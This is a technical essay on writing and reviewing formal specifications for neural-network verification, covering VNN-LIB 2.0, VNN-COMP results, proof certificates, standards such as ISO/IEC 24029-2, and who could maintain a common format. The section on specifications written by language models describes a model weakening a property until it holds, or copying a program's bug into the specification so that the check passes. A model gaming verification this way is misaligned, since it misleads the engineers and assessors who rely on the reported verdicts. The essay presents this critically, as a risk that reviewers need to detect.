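| Wrong direction: $Y_1 \le Y_0$ or $Y_2 \le Y_0$ | sat | yes | yes | yes |

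The version with "and" requires both rivals to match or beat class 0 at the same time. With scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, class 1 has won, but class 2 is still behind class 0, so the verifier does not report the misclassification. This mistake is easy to make in VNN-LIB because separate `assert` lines all have to hold, so writing one line per rival class produces the "and" version. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the competition's rules, which explicitly require a disjunction for robustness.

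For a two-sided limit, the same mistake produces a query that no network can satisfy. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark called cGAN, in which one network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. Suppose the estimate must lie between 9 and 11 metres. A violation is then an estimate below 9 *or* above 11. No number is both, so if the specification joins the two conditions with "and", the verdict is unsat however wrong the estimates are.

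Forgetting to negate the property usually causes a false alarm. On the toy network, the verifier can return the reference point itself as a "counterexample", which should make a reviewer suspicious.

A comparison written in the wrong direction is harder to notice when a low score is good. ACAS Xu networks recommend the advisory with the lowest score. An author who assumes they recommend the one with the highest would check Property 3 by looking for inputs where "clear of conflict" scores highest. If the network gave "clear of conflict" the lowest score throughout the region, the worst possible violation, this query would be unsat and the property would appear to hold. The right direction can also depend on the model file, since MathWorks appears to use a version of these networks with the signs of the scores reversed.

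### Errors in the input region and the model file

As the first section mentioned, swapped bounds make every property provable because they leave the input region empty. A less obvious case is the first example in the VNN-LIB 2.0 paper by Roy and colleagues, an old-style query with ten inputs. As printed, it requires each input to be at least 0.0 and at most 0.0, though the second number is probably a slip for 1.0. The printed region contains a single point, so an unsat verdict would cover only that input.

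A query can cover the wrong inputs if the rescaling constants in the training code change. Suppose the code turns a speed $v$ into $x = (v - 20)/10$, and the query covers speeds of at least 30, written as $x \ge 1$. After retraining on new data, the code uses $(v - 25)/10$. The same line now covers speeds of at least 35, so a proof of the query no longer applies to speeds between 30 and 35.

Bounds can also be on the wrong scale. The radii in the traffic-sign benchmark run from 1 to 15, presumably for pixel values from 0 to 255. If a network expects values from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 includes every possible image, and the property would almost certainly fail. The opposite mistake is more dangerous because the property could be easy to prove but mean almost nothing. For a network that expects values from 0 to 255, a radius of 15/255, or about 0.06, is less than the gap between adjacent pixel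 values.

A smaller version of the same problem occurs at the edge of the valid range. With a radius of 0.1, a pixel value of 0.05 gets a lower bound of −0.05, although no image has negative pixels. A proof still covers every real image, but a counterexample may contain negative pixels and so not be an image. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that there is no reason to require particular behaviour for inputs the network can never receive.

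Finally, someone may supply the wrong network. VNN-LIB's shape and type checks cannot tell the 45 ACAS Xu networks apart.

### Mistakes in published specifications

People who design these languages make mistakes in them too. In their paper on Vehicle's compiler, Daggitt and colleagues show the query for the network with inputs $a_0 + a_1$ and $a_0 - a_1$. One of its comparisons is printed as

```
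(> (* 0.5 (- x0 x1) 0))
```

The intended condition is $0.5(x_0 - x_1) > 0$. A bracket is in the wrong place, so the last 0 has become a factor in the product and `>` has only one operand. The names `x0` and `x1` are also undeclared, because the query declares a tensor `x` whose elements are `x[0]` and `x[1]`. The paper's longer example puts the operator in the middle of comparisons, as in `(0 <= y1)`, although the paper's grammar puts it first. The example also repeats two assertions. Neither query has the version line that the standard requires.

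Cordeiro and colleagues print a Vehicle specification that defines a function `robust`, which takes a label and then an image. The last line calls `robustAround` instead and passes the image first. In Roy and colleagues' paper, the typing rule for `isomorphic-to` has `equal-to` in its conclusion. Read literally, the rule would let two networks declared `equal-to` each other use different number types, and would leave `isomorphic-to` without a typing rule.

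These mistakes are presumably typos in the papers, not errors in the software. Several expert authors missed them, though, which is a good reason not to rely on careful reading. A parser or type-checker would have rejected them immediately, but it would have accepted the more worrying errors from earlier sections. The cruise-control example described acceptable behaviour instead of a violation, and the CAISAR tutorial called a 37.5% perturbation 1%.

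VNN-COMP holds an open discussion of benchmarks on GitHub each spring, but its scoring penalises only the tools' mistakes. Some benchmarks would also hide a faulty query. One benchmark for vision transformers leaves out most images for which an ordinary attack found a counterexample, and its designers warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. For the same reason, a query that accidentally omitted one of its alternatives could still produce the expected verdict year after year.

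### Checks that do not need a verifier

**Parsing and type checking** take seconds. For the toy classifier, VNN-LIB's Python package would reject `Y[0,3]` because the last score is `Y[0,2]`, but it can't detect that the author meant `Y[0,1]`. Reviewers can also compare the declared shapes with the model file. Ladner and colleagues describe the TinyImageNet benchmark's input as 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, which makes 12,288 numbers, but their overview table gives 9,408, which fits 56 by 56 pixels. A query written from the wrong description would fail the shape check.

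**Solving the query without the network** finds contradictions. The reviewer gives the assertions alone to an SMT solver, which may assign any values to the outputs. If the assertions have no solution, the query is unsat for every network, so a verifier's unsat result proves nothing about the network being checked. This test catches the swapped bounds and the impossible distance estimate. Checking only the precondition would miss the distance estimate, because that contradiction is in the outputs. Neither test catches the region with a single point, so the reviewer should also print the lowest and highest value of each input.

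Hardware engineers have long tested for *vacuous* properties, which hold only because their conditions never arise. In 2001 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. There seems to be no comparable figure for neural networks, but if the rate is close to that, testing for vacuity is probably the most useful check for the effort it takes.

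**Made-up scores** test the output condition directly. In the table above, each wrong condition gives a wrong answer for at least one of the three lists of scores. The reviewer needs one list for each way the property can fail. The last list alone, in which class 2 wins, would not expose the query that omits class 1. Real inputs with known answers also test the region and the rescaling. For example, an encounter that an expert considers clearly relevant should satisfy the precondition after conversion. These tests can miss errors near a boundary, such as a limit of 0.6 that should have been 0.59.

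Reviewers can compare a query against a second version of it. A compiler such as Vehicle's can generate this version from a high-level specification, but it reproduces any mistake in that specification, including outdated constants.

A second person can also write the specification from the natural-language requirement, without seeing the first version. For ACAS Xu's Property 3, this might well expose the one-sided condition on the heading, which no automatic check would flag.

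Reviewers can compare the two versions with an SMT solver instead of by eye. The solver can search for values that satisfy one query but not the other, again without the network. Given the correct toy query and the one with "and", it could return the scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The reviewer then only has to decide whether those scores are a violation.

Even if the solver finds no difference between the two specifications, both may contain the same mistake. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write a program from the same requirements, then ran the programs on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than chance would explain. Similarly, two people who write specifications from the same ambiguous sentence about an aircraft may well misread it in the same way.

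### Checks that use the verifier

*Mutation* means changing the query to see whether the verdict changes. The toy query with radius 0.05 is unsat, and increasing the radius to 0.1 should make it sat. If the verdict stays unsat however large the radius becomes, something is probably wrong with the query.

In the SAT ReLU benchmark, leaving out one line of the specification would make all 100 logic puzzles appear solvable, although half are not. Each network represents a puzzle made of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Its first output is at least 1 if the inputs solve the puzzle, and its second is positive if any input is something other than 0 or 1. The query requires the first output to be at least 1 and the second to be at most 0. In the usual encoding, a clause counts as true when its three parts add up to at least 1. Without the condition on the second output, setting every input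 to 0.5 would satisfy every clause, because each would total 1.5. The benchmark's designer knows which puzzles are unsolvable, so comparing the results with the known answers would immediately reveal the missing line.

Mutation requires one verifier run per change to the specification. An unchanged verdict doesn't always indicate an error, because the network may be more robust than required. Mutation also can't reveal an error that affects all versions equally, such as a stale constant.

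When a query is sat, the reviewer should convert the counterexample back to real units and show it to someone who knows the application. Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2025) warn that many methods neglect this step. They call a counterexample a false positive if it satisfies the specification but a domain expert would not consider it genuine. For example, suppose a verifier returns a counterexample to ACAS Xu's Property 1 with a distance of 0.65, an own speed of 0.47 and an intruder speed of −0.48. With the constants from the section on real-world quantities, these are about 58,961 feet, 1,167 feet per second and 24 feet per second. The intruder speed is about 16 miles per hour, and an expert would question whether an aircraft would fly that slowly.

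The constants for this conversion must come from the network's own training code. If the reviewer copies them from the query's author, the error from an outdated constant cancels out and the result looks plausible. In the example with the retrained network, an input of 1.2 would convert to a speed of 32, although the network treats it as 37.

A wrong query does the most harm when the verdict is unsat, because the reviewer has no counterexample to inspect. The reviewer can instead delete the output condition and look at some inputs that satisfy the remaining constraints.

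### Specifications written by language models

Writing specifications by hand is slow and error-prone, so *AutoSpec* (2024) generates them automatically for neural networks. Large language models can now write specifications too, and they can also act as the second author. Most of the evidence on how well they write specifications concerns ordinary programs.

Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, cite a benchmark in which models had to produce verified programs. On earlier tests with single functions, over 99% of the output was syntactically correct and over 58% passed verification. On programs made of several functions, 95.67% was syntactically correct but only 3.69% passed, and the best model reached about 7% when allowed eight attempts. Newer models may do considerably better, but the gap between the two percentages is a reason not to accept a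 specification just because it parses.

A good specification can fail because the model couldn't complete the proof, and a bad one can pass because it requires too little, so the 3.69% is not the rate of correct specifications. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) makes the same criticism of the usual method, arguing that checking a program against its specification reveals little about whether the specification captures the intent. CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark, requires a proof that the generated specification is equivalent to a reference version. This test is much stricter, but someone has to write the reference first.

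Verification can succeed because the specification repeats a bug in the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studies language models that receive both a requirement in ordinary language and a C program that may be wrong. Suppose the requirement is to return the larger of two numbers, but the program always returns the first. A model that relies too much on the code may specify that the result equals the first number. The program then passes verification, whereas a faithful specification would have exposed the bug. Similarly, nearly every ACAS Xu network violated Property 2, and a language model given those results might weaken the property until it held, although only people who understand the aircraft can decide whether the behaviour is acceptable.

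Better models won't entirely solve the problem of ambiguous requirements. *VeriTrans* (2026), which describes a system that translates requirements into logic, acknowledges that several formulas can fit the same sentence and that choosing between them generally takes domain knowledge or human judgement. A model is still useful because it can easily produce alternative formulas. An SMT solver can then find cases where they differ, and a person can decide which result is intended in those cases without reading any logic.

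### A review procedure

Reviewers should start with the checks that take the least effort. The second author should finish before anyone runs the verifier, because people look less carefully for mistakes once they have the result they wanted.

1. Write the requirement in words, with units. Give it to a second person, who writes a query without seeing the first one.
2. Record a hash of the model file. Take the rescaling constants, the order of the outputs and the rule for choosing among them from the code that trained and runs the network.
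3. Parse and type-check both queries, and match them against the model file.
4. Solve each query without the network. Print the range of every input in real units and show it to someone who knows the application.
5. Test the output condition on made-up scores, with one list for each way the property can fail. Then test the whole query on real inputs with known answers.
6. Have a solver search for cases where the two queries differ, and settle each one by going back to the requirement.
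7. Run the verifier on the agreed query and on a few altered versions that should give a different verdict. Replay any counterexample on the original network and convert it to real units.

If the network is retrained, the reviewer has to start again from step 2, even if the query hasn't changed.

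## What an assessor would need from a common format

An outside assessor, such as an aviation authority or a test laboratory, has only the files the developer hands over, and may open them years later. Unlike a reviewer inside the development team, the assessor can't ask a colleague where a number came from. To rely on an unsat verdict, the assessor has to read the property, trace it to a requirement, identify the exact network, repeat the check and know the assumptions behind it.

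### What VNN-LIB 2.0 and ONNX supply

Of an assessor's needs, VNN-LIB 2.0 best meets the need to read the property. Its grammar and formal semantics define the mathematical question in a file. But the file doesn't show whether its author forgot to negate the property, and the grammar has no place for units.

Tracing requirements is harder for a neural network than for conventional aircraft software, where a reviewer can follow each piece of code back to a requirement. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) points out that a reviewer can't do this for a trained network, because nobody chose its layers, neurons and weights to meet a particular requirement. The query is therefore the natural place to attach a requirement. But a VNN-LIB file has no field for a requirement number or for the source of a bound, so developers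 have to keep both in a separate document, and no tool checks that the document and the query still match.

The query deliberately leaves out the model file, so the assessor needs a hash of the network that the verifier read. A hash of the ONNX file alone may not be enough, because ONNX lets a model keep its weights in separate files, which someone could replace without changing the main file. *Security Assurance Case* (ONNX, 2026) describes signatures and checksums, but they protect the ONNX software package, not users' models. It also warns that ONNX's model checker works on a best-effort basis and does not run automatically when a program loads a model. A model that passes may still contain nodes that break the specification. The file does record its opset number, but until SONNX publishes its profile, that number mostly refers to operator definitions written in prose.

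VNN-COMP is a good example of what to record so that an assessor can repeat a check. Ladner and colleagues give the exact source-code version of most tools, the machine, the time limits and the software used to judge counterexamples. An assessor also needs each tool's settings, because its name and version may not determine what it did. NNV's developers, for example, choose a different method depending on the benchmark. An assessor may also need to obtain software first, since PyRAT is closed source and both NNV and CORA need MATLAB.

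The assumptions are the least complete part. A query's number type records whether its author allowed real-number reasoning, but neither file describes the program that will run the network. Cordeiro and colleagues list several ways that program can change the result, including merging layers to save time and choosing among several algorithms for convolution. They write that ONNX Runtime offers no way to fix the choice of algorithm. They also cite a study that found a 6% difference in accuracy across a whole image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise. The verifier's hardware matters too. For example, PyRAT's guarantee of floating-point soundness doesn't extend to graphics processors.

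### Proof certificates

Running the same verifier again repeats its bugs, whereas a proof certificate lets the assessor use a separate checker.

Take the network $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ from the first section, and ask whether its output $y$ can reach 1.5 for some $x$ between −1 and 1. The verifier splits the problem at zero. For $x \ge 0$ the network computes $y = x$, which leaves three inequalities:

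$$y - x \le 0, \qquad x \le 1, \qquad -y \le -1.5.$$

Adding them cancels both variables and gives $0 \le -0.5$, which is impossible. For $x \le 0$ the inequalities are $y + x \le 0$, $-x \le 1$ and $-y \le -1.5$, and their sum is the same contradiction. The certificate only has to record the split and, for each case, the multiplier applied to each inequality before adding, which is always 1 here. The checker can then confirm, without searching, that the two cases cover every $x$, that the inequalities follow from the network and the query, and that the sums are right.

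This works in general because whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some list of multipliers proves it (Farkas's lemma). *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the full certificate as a tree that copies the verifier's search. Each inner node is a case split, and each leaf holds a list of multipliers, the *proof vector*. The tree may also contain lemmas, facts the verifier derived during the search.

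Certificates can become very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. For example, storing a thousand 64-bit multipliers at each leaf of a tree with a million leaves would take about 8 gigabytes.

Few tools besides Marabou and NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, produce certificates so far. In their 2025 comparison, Cordeiro and colleagues credit Marabou, but not α,β-CROWN, with producing them. *PICID* (2025) presents a verifier that writes proofs in Alethe, a format from SMT solving, which the separate program Carcara can check. On unsat queries, the average verification time was 1.18 to 1.6 times as long with Alethe proofs as with Marabou's own proof format. Writing Alethe proofs also slowed down sat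 queries, which don't need a certificate, because the answer isn't known in advance.

On three of the four benchmarks in that work, Carcara accepted every proof it finished checking, except one for an ACAS Xu query already known to be numerically unstable. Elsewhere, faulty reasoning led to a failed proof or to a "hole" that marked the suspicious step. An assessor might reasonably prefer PICID to NeuralSAT. NeuralSAT solved more queries and was faster, but PICID produced proofs for more of the unsat queries, and Carcara checked those proofs in much less time.

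An assessor would also need to examine the checker. Marabou's built-in checker is part of the same C++ program and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could share some of the verifier's mistakes. The checker written in Imandra uses exact arithmetic but is slower. A checker that relies on the verifier's parsing of the ONNX file would also repeat any error in interpreting an operator. No certificate can show that the query expresses the requirement.

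Ladner and colleagues link VNN-COMP's longer-term goal of requiring certificates to the growing research on producing them. The 2026 results show why certificates are needed. In the regular track, 1,982 unsat answers from α,β-CROWN and 1,947 from Vibecheck counted as correct because no other tool refuted them. Vibecheck, which was built with an AI coding agent, finished second in both tracks and, unlike the winner, had no incorrect results. Still, knowing that experts wrote and understood a verifier's code would normally give an assessor some confidence, and an assessor can rely on that less when an AI model wrote most of the code. With a certificate, it matters much less who or what wrote the verifier.

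### An evidence package for one property

For ACAS Xu's Property 1, which concerns a distant and much slower intruder, a package for one of the 45 networks could contain the following.

| Item | Entry | In the query or model file? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The sentence in words, its number, and who approved it | No |
| Bounds and their sources | Distance at least 55,947.691 ft, with the reason for that figure | Rescaled number only |
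| Conversion | Subtract 19,791.091 and divide by 60,261, with the version of the training code | No |
| Query | The VNN-LIB file and its hash | Yes, except the hash |
| Network | Hashes of the ONNX file and any separate weight files; the opset | Opset only |
| Arithmetic | `float32` or `real`, and how the verifier handled rounding | Type only |
| Deployed program | Runtime version, processor, optimisation settings | No |
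| Verifier | Name, source-code version, settings, hardware, running time | No |
| Result | Unsat, the certificate, and the checker's name and version | No |
| Review | The checks on the specification, and who made them | No |

The row on bounds would have been hard to fill in, because the distance probably came from a round number in the network's own scale and may have no aeronautical justification. An assessor would want to know if the distance was chosen this way.

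Most of these entries don't belong in the query, which Roy and colleagues designed to still work after the model is re-exported. They could go in a separate file, and Vehicle's cache of hashes and verdicts already contains some of them.

### The EASA and Collins Aerospace study

In a joint study published in April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on an industrial network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings on aircraft. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimates. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the study.

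Collins also turned the case into a VNN-COMP benchmark, with three convolutional networks and 62 instances in 2026. Ladner and colleagues reproduce its three kinds of property:

- **Robustness:** between 2 and 16 inputs may vary by 5% to 40% around a point from the test data.
- **Monotonicity:** the inputs shift by 5% to 20% from such a point.
- **If-then:** the estimate must lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

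EASA concluded that formal methods can help to meet some of its key certification objectives, including those on stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023), Kirov, Rollini and colleagues kept the problem manageable by replacing each global property with local ones at points from the test data. They then combined bound calculations with a search for counterexamples by simulation. They report that the approach is applicable, but leave to future work how closely the local properties approximate the global one. This is a large gap for an assessor, because a bearing in service will produce readings that are not in the test data.

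The vocabulary could also mislead an assessor. Cofer uses "stability" for small changes around training points, which most of the verification field calls local robustness, and "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the intended operating conditions. Kirov and colleagues warn that their "stability" differs from stability in control theory. A query avoids the confusion because it specifies which inputs may change and by how much.

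Cofer also reports that Marabou was used to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it did not always turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended.

### Do standards name a query format?

The main international standard on such proofs is ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (ISO/IEC, 2023). It has clauses on kinds of property, network and method, and on the stages of a system's life, but none on file formats. The draft put to a vote (ISO/IEC, 2022) requires a stability criterion to define the input domain, the output space and the expected property, all of which a VNN-LIB query can supply. Under the draft, the criterion must also concern a whole domain rather than a set of examples. The Collins method, which checks around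 test points, would meet this requirement only in part.

The published standard also shows the weakness of prose definitions. It defines sensitivity as the extent to which outputs vary when inputs change, but in a note directly below, a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its outputs when the input changes are informative. In the draft, the note correctly had "more likely".

In aviation, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing a document called AS6983. Cofer's 2023 outline of it covers training, verification of the trained model, implementation, and tests that the implementation preserves the model's properties on the target hardware. The outline names no query format, although Cofer's list of useful tools includes α,β-CROWN, NNV and Marabou. The outline is more than three years old, so later versions may be more specific. EASA's study with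 Collins explicitly avoids recommending particular methods or tools.

The European standards committee that worked with ISO on 24029-2 is also responsible for standards to support the European AI Act, so the ISO standard could become part of European rules. The AI Act standards are still in preparation, and it is too early to say whether they will name a query format.

### Should a standard cite one?

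An assessor would first need a common format to help compare networks. Under the ISO draft, a comparison is fair only if the networks perform the same task and the criterion has the same domain and objective. With a common format, an assessor could check the domain and objective directly. However, two manufacturers' networks will rarely take the same inputs, and even the two versions of ACAS Xu need different numbers for the same property. The comparison therefore has to start with the property in real units, which VNN-LIB does not record.

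A common format would also let assessors reuse a query with a second verifier or after an update to the network. Reuse works well with a second verifier but is risky after an update, because retraining may change the rescaling.

The argument I find most persuasive in favour is about selective reporting.

The Collins benchmark comes with a script that uses an adjustable random seed to pick test points. That is harmless in a competition, but a developer seeking approval could try many seeds and submit only the results from the one that produced the most proofs. If a standard required developers to submit every query as a file, with its verdict, the assessor could pick a new seed and run the same script. The standard would also have to require developers to include failures and timeouts, since the format alone would not prevent them from being omitted.

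A standard could freeze the format too early. If ISO had named a query format in 2023, it would probably have chosen VNN-LIB 1.0, which had no grammar and no defined meaning. Standards bodies can partly avoid this problem by using an undated reference, which always points to the latest edition of a document. Each package would then have to record which edition it used, as the version line in VNN-LIB 2.0 already does.

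A required format could also favour properties that are easy to write. ISO/IEC observe that people verify local robustness more often than global robustness because the local property is easier to specify, so this bias already exists without a required format. A standard could limit this bias by requiring the full list of requirements, including those without a query, and the other evidence that supports them.

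The risk of false confidence is harder to address. A buyer who sees that a product conforms to a standard may take "verified" to mean "safe", and will probably never open the evidence package. Requiring a short statement of the region, network and arithmetic beside every claim of verification would help only the people who read it.

For now, a standard would do better to require the contents of the package and accept VNN-LIB 2.0 as one way to supply the query. Making the format compulsory after one year of competition use would be premature, especially while most verifiers can't produce a certificate to go with it.

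## Who could maintain a common format

An assessor who relies on VNN-LIB for years needs somebody to correct errors in the format, decide on new features and say when an old version is no longer safe to use. A few university researchers currently do this.

### Who decides now

In July 2025, Daggitt (2025) asked the field for feedback on version 2.0 in a mailing list post, *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*. Two of his master's students, Ann Roy and Allen Antony, were drafting what he called a "hypothetical" version 2.0, with help from the original team in Italy. People could join a meeting, reply by email or open an issue on GitHub. Four and a half months later, he announced the finished standard on the same list.

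Roy and colleagues describe the consultation as extensive and the response as overwhelmingly positive. They thank sixteen people, including developers of Marabou, CAISAR and DNNV. Little of the discussion took place on the public list, vnn-list, which Clark Barrett opened in April 2019. By early 2026 the list had only 27 threads. Two of them were about the standard, and both contain only Daggitt's own message.

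In the release notice, Daggitt invites anyone who wants a new feature to get in touch. Neither the notice nor the paper explains who accepts changes, how long a version will be supported or who funds the work. A company that plans to depend on VNN-LIB should look for this information, and for the licence, in the standard document and the code repositories. It should also ask who will maintain the format in five years, since Daggitt worked on the concept, the syntax, the semantics and the Agda code, and the students will presumably have graduated by then.

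VNN-COMP's organisers have at least as much influence, because developers support what the competition uses. If the organisers move fully to version 2.0 in 2027, as they plan, they will in effect retire version 1.0. The teams that enter tools also have influence. Their votes kept the four benchmarks available only in version 2.0 out of the regular track.

### What a maintainer has to settle

Roy and colleagues call their Agda library the canonical reference implementation, but there is also a standard document, and most developers will use the C++ parser. If these disagree about what a specification means, someone has to decide which one is authoritative. The published paper contains slips whose intended meaning is obvious, but the intended meaning may not be obvious in future errors.

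Release 0.0.1 of the Python package `vnnlib` was David Shriver's parser for VNN-LIB 1.0. The VNN-LIB team now publishes its parser for VNN-LIB 2.0 under the same name, so a script that installs `vnnlib` without specifying a release gets a different program and may stop working.

VNN-LIB's solver database installs each registered verifier, runs its `supports` command and records the output. Users can then search for a tool that handles, for example, polynomial constraints and convolution. Because the database relies on each tool's own output, it would still list a tool with a faulty implementation. A conformance test would check the implementation with small queries whose answers are known. For the network that computes $|x|$ on inputs from −1 to 1, "output at least 1" is sat and "output greater than 1" is unsat, so a tool that confuses `>=` with `>` gets one of them wrong.

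**Errata.** Users need a public list of known mistakes, and need to know which earlier verdicts each one affects.

Roy and colleagues mention no grant funding. The competition has to pay for rented computers, and one full run could take 2,340 machine-hours, with 13 tools each spending up to six hours on each of 30 benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues published their evaluation software partly so that teams could test their tools without using up the organisers' budget. The VNN-COMP website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, offers sponsors a logo in return for their support.

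### An academic initiative: SMT-LIB

SMT-LIB, on which Demarchi and colleagues modelled VNN-LIB, is the closest precedent. According to SMT-LIB's *Credits*, Silvio Ranise and Cesare Tinelli created it in 2002. Tinelli, Pascal Fontaine and Clark Barrett (who also opened vnn-list) now coordinate it, and the project has continued after two earlier coordinators left.

SMT-LIB's coordinators settle questions of meaning themselves. For example, some solvers had implemented `bv2nat` and `nat2bv`, two functions that appeared in the documentation. In *bitvector overflow and conversion (to/from integers) operators*, the coordinators ruled that these functions were only aids for defining other operators, and named the operators that solvers should support instead.

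The SMT-LIB coordinators also chose to have no official implementation. After Norrman (2026) asked about progress on the next version in *Question about the current state of SMT-LIB 3*, Tinelli replied that the coordinators want the reference document to be the only source of truth. In practice, Guillaume Bury's program Dolmen has checked new benchmarks since 2022, which is a lot of responsibility for one developer. In March 2026, over a year after version 2.7 of the language came out, Bury wrote that he had finished support for it some time earlier but had forgotten to release it.

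SMT-LIB handles errata well. Its *Language* page lists dated releases of each version, and its change log records what each release corrected. The coordinators are also careful about compatibility. Apart from one new command and three symbols with a new special meaning, SMT-LIB 2.7 accepts everything that 2.6 did.

SMT-LIB releases new versions slowly, however. Version 2.6 first appeared in July 2017 and version 2.7 in February 2025. Version 3 still had no reference document in March 2026, more than four years after the coordinators put a proposal online. That pace may suit logic better than neural networks, since ONNX published two new operator sets in 2026 alone. Money has also been scarce, and all the funding SMT-LIB lists dates from 2005 to 2009.

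### A working group inside ONNX

ONNX has more formal rules. It joined LF AI, part of the Linux Foundation, in November 2019. Its contributors elect a steering committee every year, and candidates nominate themselves. In the term that ended in May 2025, the five members came from Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia, Intel and AMD.

An ONNX working group could not maintain VNN-LIB permanently, because working groups are temporary under ONNX's rules. They hand their results to special interest groups, which are permanent. According to ONNX's *SIGs* page, these groups maintain parts of the project, so one of them would have to take on VNN-LIB.

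Earlier ONNX groups have a mixed record. According to an older ONNX list, the groups on control flow and low-precision numbers finished, and their work was included in ONNX 1.3 and 1.5. A group meant to identify the operators that mobile devices must support stopped in January 2020, and a group on compliance testing became part of a special interest group "for now". These are only a few cases, but the groups that finished added features that ONNX's users wanted, while VNN-LIB needs something much closer to the other two groups' work, which was defining a subset and checking compliance. SONNX, the current group on safety, still has similar work to finish.

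Only ONNX's maintainers can set the definition of convolution for everyone, which makes them attractive candidates to maintain a common format. But they can do that without maintaining the query language, and the companies on the ONNX committee have little reason to spend time on that language. The project's stated focus is currently inference, which means running trained models.

### A consortium or foundation

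The Khronos Group, an industry consortium best known for graphics standards, maintains a competitor to ONNX called NNEF. Khronos published version 1.0 in June 2018 and the fifth revision in February 2022, and is developing version 2.0 in the open. The verification field chose ONNX even though NNEF has had steady, documented maintenance, so a well-run maintainer is not enough to get a format adopted.

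A foundation also needs enough members to fill its committees. The Eclipse Foundation hosts a group for Sparkplug, a specification for messages between industrial devices. *Sparkplug Working Group Steering Committee & Specification Committee Election Results 2026* lists four seats, two of which went to employees of the same company without a vote and two of which stayed vacant. VNN-LIB has a handful of interested companies at most, so it could easily have the same problem.

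Formal procedure also takes time. RISC-V, which maintains an open design for processor instructions, allows about three and a half months in one new specification group's timetable for proposals, reviews, approvals and elections before anyone starts to write the group's charter. Daggitt's group went from a rough draft to a released standard in about four and a half months.

### A formal standards body

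ISO/IEC and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC have the authority regulators look for. They can also adopt a property language from industry, as IEC did with PSL, a language for properties of hardware designs. PSL began at IBM as Sugar. The industry group Accellera chose it as the basis for a common language in 2002, the engineers' association IEEE published it as a standard in 2005, and IEC adopted it in 2007. By then, chip companies were using such languages every day, but VNN-LIB is not yet in daily industrial use.

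A standards body's weak point as a maintainer is that it corrects errors slowly. A university group could fix a mistake like the reversed note on sensitivity in ISO/IEC 24029-2 in a day, but a standards body has to issue a formal correction or wait for the next edition, and ISO normally reviews a standard only every five years.

None of these organisations has published a plan for VNN-LIB, so the table below is a judgement based on how they work elsewhere.

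| | Academic group | ONNX | Consortium | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes the meaning | A few coordinators | A special interest group | Member companies | National delegations |
| Retiring old versions | Competition stops using them | Tied to ONNX releases | Members agree a date | New edition replaces the old |
| Conformance | Volunteers' tools | Shared public tests | Paid test programme | Separate test laboratories |
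| Errata | Days to months | Next release | Next revision | Often years |
| Who pays | Universities, a few grants | Contributors' employers | Membership fees | Experts' employers, sales of the text |

### Conflicts of interest

The people who write VNN-LIB also build tools that use it. Daggitt develops Vehicle and is a co-author of the paper on Marabou 2.0. The group in Genoa lists VNN-LIB on its website, Neural Verification, next to its own verifier, NeVer2. People who build tools know which features are practical, but they also have a reason to favour the features that their own tools need or already support.

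The competition has a similar overlap, since nine of the thirteen tools in 2026, including the top six, came at least partly from institutions where one of its organisers works. The organisers publish their rules, software and results, so others can check the scores, but the choice of what to score is harder to check. If most teams' tools can't handle a new feature, those teams have little reason to vote for a benchmark that uses it.

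Vendors of closed verifiers, such as PyRAT, benefit if conformance is judged by the tool's own report, because outsiders can't inspect how the tool handles rounding. An independent test would be a better basis for trust, and a vendor with a good tool should welcome one.

Regulators depend on researchers to explain the format and on vendors to supply the evidence, and they may have few people who can judge either. A regulator could reduce this dependence by paying people outside the tool teams to write the conformance tests.

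### Two proposals as a test

Besides the proposal to add network derivatives, Roy and colleagues have received one for a standard certificate format. Derivatives look like a small addition, but someone has to define them. Take

$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

The function $g(x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But ReLU has no derivative at zero, and machine learning libraries usually use 0 there. With that convention, the chain rule gives $g$ a derivative of $0 + 0 = 0$ at $x = 0$. A query for a point where the derivative is below 0.5 is then sat under the libraries' convention and unsat under ordinary mathematics. For `float32` queries, it is unclear what a derivative would mean, because a function on 32-bit numbers changes in tiny jumps.

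An academic group is best placed to settle the convention for operators with a kink. It can try a definition, see what problems it causes in the next competition and revise it. ONNX's maintainers would have to agree on a rule for every such operator, for a purpose outside the project's main focus. A standards body might adopt the wrong convention and keep it for years.

A certificate format needs more outside involvement. Marabou has its own format and PICID writes proofs in Alethe, so choosing either would give some developers a head start. SMT-LIB is a discouraging precedent, because its command for requesting a proof leaves the form of the proof to the solver. In the discussion that Norrman started, Haniel Barbosa, a past organiser of the SMT competition, said that validating proofs of unsatisfiability is trickier than checking solutions.

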